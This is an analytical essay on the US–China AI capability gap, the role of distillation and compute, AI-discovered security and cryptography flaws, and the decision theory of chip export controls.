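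Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones on its capability index by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Small differences in score can change such figures a lot. In Epoch AI's table, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 when it came out on 7 April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 eight months earlier. Thirteen days after GLM-5.1, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. That 1.7-point improvement cut China's lag by three months, though each score has a margin of error of several points.

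Epoch AI also compares open models with closed ones, and finds that the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so this is close to a comparison between the countries, but it is weak evidence that the lead has shrunk from seven months to four. Epoch AI also puts the same gap at eight points on the index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to cover that distance, and at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year it would take almost seven months.

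Percentages are even less useful. Stanford University reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, on a ranking based on which answers users prefer. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 per cent in October. Scores on such rankings are usually around 1,500, so 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and users would choose the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. But the percentage depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the lead to 1.6 per cent without changing how often users prefer each model. Users also ask many questions that both models answer well, so their votes are a poor measure of how good the models are at hacking or research.

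Moonshot announced a much larger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026, and estimates of how far it trailed the best American models depended heavily on the tests used. Using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scaling01 put the gap at about a month and a half. On Epoch AI's index it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese labs do well at, make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's index accounts for each test's difficulty, and Kimi K3 did poorly on one of the hardest. On FrontierMath it was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests in Moonshot's announcement, but none of the 35 measured hacking or serious mathematics.

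The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a lag in hacking ability similar to the one on Epoch AI's index. It tested two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and concluded that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

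| Measure | Period | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI's index, open models | early 2026 | 4 months on average (8 points) |
| UK AISI's hacking tests, open models | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 (scaling01) | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 (scaling01) | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

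About five months is a reasonable estimate of how far Chinese models trailed American ones in mid-2026, though it is probably a little low. The comparisons behind it count from each model's release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it, and scaling01 thinks American labs' longer safety testing could add a month to the true gap. A model can also match another's score while needing many more chips to answer the same number of questions. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 says it reasons less efficiently than American models.

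### Is the lead growing again?

Reports from the last three months of 2026 differ on how close China is to matching American models. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Six weeks later, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 or 12 points behind the leading closed models on the same index. Newer American models could explain part of this difference, and Artificial Analysis may also have changed its scoring between the two reports.

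In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Ahmed blamed export controls, immature Chinese chip systems and a crackdown on distillation. EconoTimes reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, might not appear until 2027, and that the time between Moonshot's releases could stretch from six months to 12 or more.

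These are forecasts, and nobody has yet measured a wider gap. The 19 November rule against renting chips abroad can't explain much of a delay to a model due the same month, because companies already had most of the chips they would train it on. An existing shortage is a more likely cause. If the gap does reach nine months in 2027, the new rule and the crackdown on distillation will both have been in effect, so it will be hard to tell how much each contributed.

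Chinese developers have predicted a wider gap before. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told a conference in Beijing in January that the gap might be widening, according to TheWhiteBox's *US China war guide for 2026 part two*. The head of Alibaba's Qwen models put his team's chance of beating OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. Over the next six months the measured gap stayed the same or shrank. However, Tang may have been thinking of unreleased American models, and Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by the end of February.

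The long-run trend also depends on which index is used. When scaling01 extended the trend lines, they showed that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch AI's. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot was improving by 13.8 points a year, OpenAI by 14.3, and Anthropic by 18, or 25 if Mythos Preview is counted. The forecast that America will pull away therefore depends a good deal on Anthropic.

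### What a short lead says about compute

Huang's best evidence that algorithms can make up for chips comes from Epoch AI's estimates. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking appeared four months later and took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as many. Grok 4 scored 147 on the index and Kimi scored 145.

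Ho and colleagues found that each doubling of training compute was worth about two and a half months of progress, so Grok 4's extra compute should have been worth about 17 months. Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it is several times too high, something other than compute made up most of the difference. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison, since OpenAI seems to have used its chips better than xAI. GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute as Kimi and scored five points more.

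This could mean that Moonshot's researchers are very good, or that they had help. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the ability of Chinese models into two parts. The home-grown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The American-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, researchers who return from America, and the use of American models to do the research. A five-month gap could result from almost any mixture of the two, and the mixture matters more for policy than the size of the gap. Refusing chips has achieved little if most of the Chinese ability is home-grown, but if most of it is American-derived, refusing chips may have worked quite well while other routes offset the benefit.

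#### How much distillation contributes

The figures for distillation come mainly from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Washington think tank SCSP, Anthropic says four Chinese firms used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts for at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes more than 28.8 million of them to Alibaba's operators, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax reportedly switched almost half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

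Copying Claude does not appear to be the main source of Chinese labs' ability. Alibaba collected the most exchanges with Claude, but Moonshot has built better models with about an eighth as many, and DeepSeek has stayed close to the frontier with hardly any. The comparison is rough, because the counts cover different periods and leave out whatever the companies took from OpenAI and Google. Still, it suggests that how a lab uses the copied answers matters more than how many it has.

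Beren (2026) works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other companies' models, and says in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that labs mostly use the copied answers to give a model a reasonable starting point. The large gains come afterwards, when the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check and training rewards it for getting them right. Without copied answers, a lab could pay people to write examples, at much greater cost and trouble. On this account, ending distillation completely would make Chinese models more expensive and somewhat later, but it wouldn't stop them. The later stage of training matters most and needs a lot of chips, which supports Patel's argument.

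Chinese labs seem to think distillation is worth the effort. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many of these labs turned to Google's models when Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down on the practice. A crackdown therefore has to cover every leading American company, or the labs will copy from whichever one is left.

#### Ideas that nobody has to steal

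Chinese labs learn what is possible from American releases, and that help is impossible to cut off. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024 without publishing the details of its training. DeepSeek's engineers had to work out the method, but they already knew that it existed and roughly what it could do. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's model, and by SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's chart, the gap between the countries fell from 26 points in September 2023 to about three. By November 2025 it was back to about nine.

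Since the first reasoning model, American models have improved more than twice as fast on the index as before, but China's lag in months has not grown. Chinese labs would probably have fallen further behind if they had relied only on their own discoveries, with a fraction of the compute. The steady lag is fairly good evidence that ideas spread from America to China within months. Chips still matter, because a lab needs them to put the ideas to use.

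### Has a Chinese lab matched Mythos Preview?

Huang told Patel in April that China already had the compute to train a model like Mythos Preview. The best official test of a Chinese model against it came 15 weeks later. Kimi K3 scored less than half as well as the leading American models at turning known flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

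Kimi K3 did much better on another test, a simulated company network that an attacker has to take over in 32 steps. The British institute estimates in *AI cyber capabilities cross the 32 step attack line* that a person would need about 20 hours to do this. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the test. Kimi K3 completed it in July, but in only one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the testers gave the model its initial access.

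A Chinese lab partly matched Mythos Preview on one hacking test in three and a half months, but fell far short of it on another. NIST calls the results preliminary. The testers used few tests, and they switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full capabilities.

Kimi K3.1 Pro might have narrowed the gap in October, but it's hard to tell from the public version. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot deliberately limited that version's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A low hacking score could now mean that Moonshot can't build a model like Mythos Preview or that it has chosen not to release one, so America can no longer judge from public models what the Chinese government could get from a Chinese lab.

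scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored about 155.5 in July. If Moonshot's trend continues, it would reach 161 in late December 2026, eight and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The trend for all Chinese models reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a plausible range from the end of December to June.

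Chinese labs could take 11 months to match Mythos Preview without having slowed down. In a June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though it was unclear how much better it was at finding them. A lab that stays five months behind the trend should need about a year to match a model seven months ahead of it.

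#### Could China have trained it?

Rough arithmetic gives Huang some support. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40 per cent of that in a long training run. Corvino estimated that China's dedicated training chips were equal to 128,000 H100s. Together they could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about 113 days.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Mythos Preview took more compute to train than Grok 4. Epoch AI's table has no estimate for Anthropic's recent models, and Huang gave Patel no number. scaling01 repeats a rumour that the model has 10 trillion parameters, several times as many as Kimi K3. If it needed ten times as much compute as Grok 4, the same Chinese chips would take three years to train it. Even a 113-day run would have required one lab to have all the chips and use none for experiments.

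The delay since April can't settle the matter, because companies with plenty of chips have also failed to keep up. EconoTimes reports that Amazon, which designs its own AI chips and runs some of the world's largest data centres, took 177 days to reach the level of Claude Fable 5. Google has far more compute than any Chinese lab, but scaling01 found that it had already fallen behind the best Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index in July. Compute is clearly not enough by itself, so a Chinese lab might have had the chips for Mythos Preview but lacked the skill, as Huang's claim allows.

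Patel's worry also remains plausible, since for at least three months no public Chinese model could do what Mythos Preview did. Nobody can say how much sooner one would have appeared if Moonshot had owned more chips, because that would require comparing the same lab with more chips and with fewer.

### What Anthropic did with its head start

Anthropic used the time for Project Glasswing, a programme that gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. It worked well for Firefox, whose developers got through more than a year's worth of fixes in a month.

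Elsewhere the repairs have gone slowly. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). That is a repair rate of about 4 per cent after seven months. The true rate may be higher, since a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. But Firefox has a paid security team, while volunteers maintain a lot of the world's shared software, and they have no extra time to fix the thousands of flaws a model can find.

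Anthropic's own head start was also far shorter than America's. GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview at hacking in the tests Graylin cites, came out on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By then the public could use two models with roughly the ability Anthropic had held back in April, and no Chinese lab had caused this.

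Refusing chips to China could have given Glasswing's partners more time against the Chinese government, but not against people who misuse American models. OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse a dangerous request and close the account that sent it, but they can't do that with a model running in a Chinese data centre. Patel's argument depends only on the extra time against the Chinese government. The unfixed flaws show how little of that time the defenders have managed to use so far, but they are also a reason he might want a longer lead.

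#### The weaknesses in cryptography

A second case began on 5 December 2026 with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The companies announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the American government first, named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected.

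Outsiders have confirmed part of this. Britain's cybersecurity agency said the discovery is new and valid, and that it concerns algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to a Financial Times report that Bloomingbit relayed.

The companies could warn people before a rival made the same discovery, or at least before one announced it. This is the benefit Patel had in mind, and it is much larger than a month of bug fixes. But replacing cryptography is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have money, expert staff and full knowledge of the problem, expect to finish switching to the new standards in the first half of 2027. If China is five months behind, one of its labs might find the same weaknesses in May. Most banks, hospitals and ministries will take longer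 than that. Switching also doesn't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

The head start is also hard to keep once people know about it. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests any lab with a similar model could do so. Every such lab now knows from the announcement that there is something to look for, just as DeepSeek did from OpenAI's first reasoning model. The companies could hardly have avoided this, because nobody would hurry to replace their cryptography without being told why.

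### Using the lead to slow down

Amodei opposes a general pause, but he wants to use some of the lead for safety. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require outside testing of frontier models, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. The law would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

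The wait would set research back by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using their older models. If the new model made research 50 per cent faster, then in 90 days without it researchers would do work that would have taken 60 days with it, so they would lose 30 days. A lab that produced two much stronger models a year would lose 40 to 60 days a year. A five-month lead could absorb that loss for two or three years, even if China didn't slow down.

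The waits would shorten the lead more if AI took over most of the research. If each new model made research ten times as fast, two waits a year would take between three and a half and five and a half months off the lead, using it all up in about a year. The waits would also be most valuable then, because people would have the least time to notice that something was wrong.

Outsiders could carry out one serious study during each wait of 60 to 90 days, since METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. Fixing whatever they found might take much longer. Nobody knows how long it would take to make a very capable model safe, so a lead of a few months might not be enough. Amodei once imagined a six-month stop, assuming a two-year lead, but six months is longer than the current lead.

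Whether China would then overtake depends on how much of its models' ability is home-grown and how much comes from American models. mtslive points out in *America First* that some people argue both that China would pass a slower America and that Chinese models advance by copying American ones. These claims are in tension, because a lab that mainly copies will slow down when it runs out of new things to copy, as the follower does in Gan's model. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer think that how many months China is behind is the wrong question. They would rather know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They also want more effort put into preventing distillation, which may contribute a lot to China's progress and is easier to stop than espionage.

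Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic. By his figures, America has nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He thinks the lab's advantage might make its research 1.9 times as fast if the two labs' models were equally good. The American lab could therefore reduce its research to the Chinese lab's level, still keep pace, and use the remaining chips for safety work. He adds that recklessness also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

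His comparison assumes that both labs have to make their own discoveries. A follower has an easier job, so if an American lab cut its research to the Chinese level, its lead would probably shrink until the Chinese lab caught up. His argument is stronger after that point, because America would have lost its lead in models but would still have the chips to move faster whenever it chose.

Theft could bring that moment forward overnight. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a finished model or the methods behind it. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, points to a break-in at OpenAI in July, when Hacktron, a small security company, took control of two employees' accounts. A government's hackers should be able to do at least as well.

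Even then, America could run far more copies of the stolen model than China could. Parrack calculates that if China used half its compute for research and a single American lab matched that amount, America would have 17 times as much left for everything else. Refusing to sell China chips protects this advantage, but it can't give the defenders back the months they were counting on.

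## Deciding when the length of the period is unknown

American officials have to grant or refuse chip licences before anyone can know whether the next few years will be decisive, so they risk two mistakes. If they refuse licences and the competition lasts for decades, America will have given up sales and sent customers to Huawei for very little benefit. If they grant them and the competition is short, they will have strengthened a rival when it mattered most. They can't rule out either mistake, but they can ask which would do more harm and which they could correct later.

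### Eight possible worlds

In their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) start from three questions. Will AI accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy? Is China racing for the frontier, or does it plan to imitate American models and sell the copies cheaply? Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds. They give explicit advice on export controls only for the four in which China is racing.

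| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China racing | Advice on chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Tighten controls as far as officials can enforce them |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | None on exports; protect compute, model weights and key staff |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Controls may buy time, but are useless if China has good chips of its own |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | None; one option is to use the brief lead to strengthen defences |
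| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Keep controls, without hindering the use of American systems abroad |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | None; keep the critical parts of the AI industry at home |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Controls help less, and in extreme cases could do harm |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | None; compete to spread American systems abroad |

MacCarthy's case for looser controls rests on the first question. It is roughly right in World 7 but not in World 5, where AI levels off and Sullivan and Feldman still want controls. He also noted how good Chinese models had become, so he may have thought that catching up was easy. If so, his conclusion depends at least as much on the second question. Sullivan was sure that the H200 decision was wrong, and Brookings reports that he told The New York Times it was "nuts".

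The advice for World 3 depends on why catching up is easy. If China had a good alternative to American chips, as Huang says it does, controls would achieve almost nothing. If Chinese labs kept up through distillation, theft or the spread of know-how, controls would be less valuable than in World 1 but could still slow them down.

The framework has no dates, so it puts superintelligence in 2028 and in 2038 in the same world, although chips sold this year would matter far more to the first. (Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, set a similar exercise with four worlds in 2035.) Officials also can't simply find out which world they are in and then choose a policy, because export controls make catching up harder, as Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge, and whether China races will depend partly on how hard Beijing thinks it is to catch up.

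They advise officials to plan for the likeliest world and then hedge against the worst ones, especially World 1. They also recommend choosing policies that work in several worlds or can be reversed, and revising the odds as evidence arrives. This is sensible, but they don't say how much weight to give an unlikely world.

### The break-even chance

Some simple arithmetic helps with that. Suppose that refusing chips costs America C if the period is long and nothing if it is short. If the period is short, losing the competition would cost V, and refusal lowers the chance of losing by d. Let p be the chance that the period is short. Refusal then has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and an expected benefit of pdV, so it pays when:

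p > C / (C + dV)

Let C be 1 and V be 100, so that losing is a hundred times as bad as refusing chips needlessly. If refusal cuts the chance of losing by five percentage points, d is 0.05, and refusal is the better choice when the chance of a short period is more than about 17 per cent. If refusal cuts the chance of losing by only one point, the break-even chance is 50 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The table shows how much the break-even chance changes with V and d, with C still at 1.

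| Size of the loss (V) | d = 0.01 | d = 0.05 | d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 67% | 33% |
| 100 | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 2% | 0.5% |

With V at 100, someone who puts the chance of a short period at 30 per cent should refuse to sell chips if d is 0.05 and sell them if d is 0.01. So two people with the same view of how soon powerful AI will arrive can still disagree about selling chips.

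The most disputed numbers are d and V. The value of d depends on how much compute China loses, how many months that adds to the lead, and how much those months change the outcome. Selling China a million H200s might shorten the lead by five or six weeks. For d to be 0.05, each month of lead would have to lower America's chance of losing by about four percentage points. That is plausible if AI is rapidly improving itself, but hard to believe if armed forces take ten years to adopt it. V ranges even more widely, from a month of missed software repairs to permanent domination by a rival.

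People disagree even about whether C is positive. Amodei and Kahl would keep chips from China in a long competition too, so on their view refusal is the better choice whatever the chance of a short period, and the narrow-moment argument is unnecessary. Huang thinks C is very large. For the commercial part of C, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on rented chips could take between $44 billion and $62 billion off Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Even the higher figure is only about 0.2 per cent of America's annual output. Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said that a backlog of orders for newer chips would protect the company's total revenue. So if C is large, most of it must come from what happens to the Chinese chip industry later.

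Halving a sale roughly halves both its benefit to America and its harm, so the break-even chance stays about the same. The small effect of a single shipment is therefore not a reason to allow it.

The formula favours refusal by assuming that refusing chips costs nothing if the period is short. If refusal costs C either way, it is justified only when p is greater than C/(dV). The two break-even figures then rise from 17 to 20 per cent and from 50 to 100 per cent, so with d at 0.01 refusal would do no better than break even, even if the period were certain to be short.

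### When the loss has no limit

Taken literally, losing "everything", as Huang put it, could mean a loss worse than any finite loss. As V grows, the break-even chance falls towards zero. With V at a million and d at 0.01, it is one in 10,001. If V has no limit, refusal is the better choice however unlikely a short period is and however little refusal helps.

Evidence then can't change the answer unless it proves that p or d is exactly zero. The answer would be the same if METR found that AI research had slowed down, or if Huawei tripled its output. The same reasoning would forbid selling China ordinary microprocessors, which was Huang's objection to Patel. It would also justify bombing Chinese data centres if that reduced the chance of the loss at all.

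The argument has the same structure as Pascal's wager, in which any chance of eternal life outweighs any earthly sacrifice. *Pascal's Wager*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, points out that most versions of the wager never assess the evidence for God's existence. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call this way of thinking infinity obsession. They imagine people who could build an excellent but finite utopia and are almost certain that an infinitely good outcome is impossible. These people would probably still devote nearly all their resources to looking for the infinite one, and would keep looking even as each failure made them more certain it did not exist.

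This reasoning is hard to reject without accepting something else that seems wrong. In the paper's main example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999. Each further swap also multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps, the chance that your ticket works is less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

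Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has one of three unattractive features. A timid theory allows you to turn down some swap however large the reward. A reckless one requires you to give up a certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. The third kind allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Recklessness leads to infinity obsession, which a timid theory can avoid, perhaps by putting an upper limit on how much anything can matter. But the same choice arises with losses, where they think timidity is, if anything, even harder to defend. Extra years of suffering don't seem to matter less when there have already been many.

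#### Unlimited losses on both sides

Diderot replied to Pascal that other gods might also offer infinite rewards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* observes that the source need not be a god, since a machine that produced infinite pleasure would also qualify.

Somebody could make the same reply about chips. Suppose that America would permanently lose its technological position if Chinese chips became the world standard, and that this loss is also unlimited. Then any chance that refusing to sell would cause it justifies selling. Huang's reversal of the narrow moment doesn't go this far, but anyone willing to assume an unlimited loss from selling can also assume one from refusing.

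If both losses are unlimited and equally bad, the only sensible way to compare policies is by which makes an unlimited loss less likely. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar rule for gains, under which a higher chance of an infinite payoff outweighs any finite consideration. For chips, the evidence about timelines, Huawei's factories and the speed of catch-up becomes relevant again, because all of it affects the two probabilities. But jobs, trade and better-protected software don't count under this rule, because their value is finite.

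#### Large losses still count

None of this justifies ignoring a very large but finite loss. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that a theory that gives no weight to small chances of preventing a catastrophe will usually also imply that it isn't worth fastening a seatbelt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors. Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, also called it naive to say that reducing extinction risk should come before everything else even at odds of one in a quadrillion.

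Wilkinson (2022) argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that a gamble with any chance of success, however small, is better than a modest certain good if its finite reward is large enough. He accepts that this seems absurd, but says that people's intuitions about small risks are unreliable. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Eric Schwitzgebel takes nearly the opposite view in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He thinks people can reasonably put formal decision theory aside when huge values lead it to bad results.

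Chip policy doesn't require anyone to settle this dispute. The paradox is about chances like one in 10²¹, while serious forecasters put the chance of very capable AI within a few years at tens of per cent. Even if only one such case in ten led to a decisive period, the chance would be a few per cent, which is far higher than the risks that make people wear seatbelts. The calculation works with numbers like these, provided that those who fear the loss estimate its rough size. It is much easier to challenge a claim that the loss would be a thousand times the cost of refusing chips than a claim that it would be "everything".

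### What officials can undo

Once a chip is in a Chinese data centre, America can't get it back. BIS does not normally try to stop data centres using chips they already have, even outside China. Its May guidance, quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), says that "until further notice" the guidance does not require bona fide operators to stop using or servicing their chips. A Malaysian operator might obey a later order to stop, because it wants to buy more American chips, but a Chinese operator that America had already cut off would have little reason to.

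The harm from selling chips to China fades as China's other compute grows, but the models that Chinese labs trained on those chips, and whatever the labs learned from training them, would last longer.

A Chinese chip industry that grows because of a refusal to sell is also impossible to undo, and it doesn't weaken with time. Huawei's engineers will keep what they have learned, and Chinese developers who have rewritten their software won't quickly go back to Nvidia. A mistaken sale therefore does most harm in the first few years, while a mistaken refusal does most harm after Chinese factories have had time to expand.

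Officials who expect to learn a lot soon have a reason to refuse sales for now. They can sell next year the chips they refuse this year, but they can't take back chips that have already shipped. Waiting another year would also do little harm at present, since Huawei already sells every chip it makes. Selling might not slow the Chinese industry much anyway, because Beijing has been limiting its companies' purchases.

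Officials can give the same reasons for waiting every year. Ten yearly refusals, each sensible on its own, amount to a permanent ban that nobody considered as a whole. Officials could avoid this by saying in advance what evidence would lead them to allow sales, such as several years in which AI progress slowed or Chinese labs caught up without American chips or models.

### Costs that grow with time

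Ding thinks controls look worse the longer the competition lasts. In ChinAI, he warns that they may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and lead companies to rearrange their supply chains so that future controls no longer affect them. If America uses its influence over chips in 2026 and the decisive period comes in 2038, it may have much less left by then.

The damage to safety cooperation that Ding warns of could also grow. One proposal for enforcing an agreement on AI is to build features into chips that let inspectors verify how developers use them. If Chinese labs had moved to Huawei's chips, inspectors couldn't use features in American chips to check what those labs were doing.

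Supporters of controls reply that "short" and "long" leave out the years in between. If the decisive period came in 2032, the wait would be long by Amodei's standards, but China's lack of EUV machines might still leave its developers without enough compute then.

Adding those years can change the result of the break-even calculation. With C at 1, V at 100 and d at 0.05, a 10 per cent chance of a short period isn't enough to justify refusal, since the expected benefit is 0.5 and the expected harm is 0.9. If there is also a 40 per cent chance that the period comes in the early 2030s, and continued refusal would then produce a net benefit of 2, the expected benefit rises to 1.3. The chance of a long competition falls to 50 per cent, which lowers the expected harm to 0.5, so refusal is justified.

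The reply depends heavily on controls on chipmaking equipment, because refusing to sell China finished chips makes little difference once Chinese factories can make enough good ones. The harms Ding describes would also still occur eventually if the competition lasted into the 2040s.

### Between selling nothing and selling everything

Selling only older chips, the compromise Huang prefers, doesn't limit China's total compute, because buyers can order more of them. A policy of staying one generation behind also becomes looser over time, because each new Nvidia generation allows China to buy a better chip than before. A fixed limit on performance would become stricter relative to the best American chips, but it would also give Chinese buyers more reason to switch to Huawei.

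The January rule requires checks on customers and on American supply, as well as independent testing of the chips in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. These conditions may keep chips from the Chinese military, but they don't stop a commercial lab from using its chips to catch up.

A cap on volume limits total compute directly, so its effect depends on where officials set it. The H200 terms allowed China half as many chips as American customers bought. If Washington applied that ratio to every generation and China bought its full share, America would have only a two-to-one advantage in new American chips. Under the lead formula with g at 12, a two-to-one advantage in effective compute gives a lead of just over three months, while a tenfold advantage gives 11 months. A cap of 5 per cent would do far less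 harm but would also do little to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software.

Rental is more promising in principle. Chinese developers who rent Nvidia's chips still write software for them, which is what Huang wants, while the chips stay in countries where America has some influence. An operator can end a customer's access in a day. The customer keeps any model it has already trained, so ending access limits future training and the number of copies the customer can run, but doesn't undo what the customer has already done.

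Since November, large rentals have required a licence. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of computing power, in one data centre or a group of linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s, enough for many companies but far fewer than in a frontier training cluster. BIS could license larger rentals for short periods and withdraw permission if a decisive period seemed near. Chinese companies would know this, so they would probably rent what they could while continuing to prepare to use Huawei's chips.

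An arrangement that officials can reverse is useful only if they are willing to reverse it in time. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, on suspicion that it had diverted Nvidia's chips to China. In November 2026 the treasury secretary said the department had been late to restrict exports to the company. According to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, President Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If the decisive period lasts only two or three years, a delay like this one could use up most of it.

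Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer to work than controls on chips, so they suit a later decisive period. They also slow the Chinese chip industry, which refusing to sell chips encourages. America could combine them with any policy on chips, including Huang's. The main difficulty is that Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment. Tang reports that a Senate bill would compel allies to match American restrictions. Without the allies' cooperation, Chinese factories could buy many of the same tools elsewhere, and American toolmakers would lose the sales with little effect on Chinese chipmaking.
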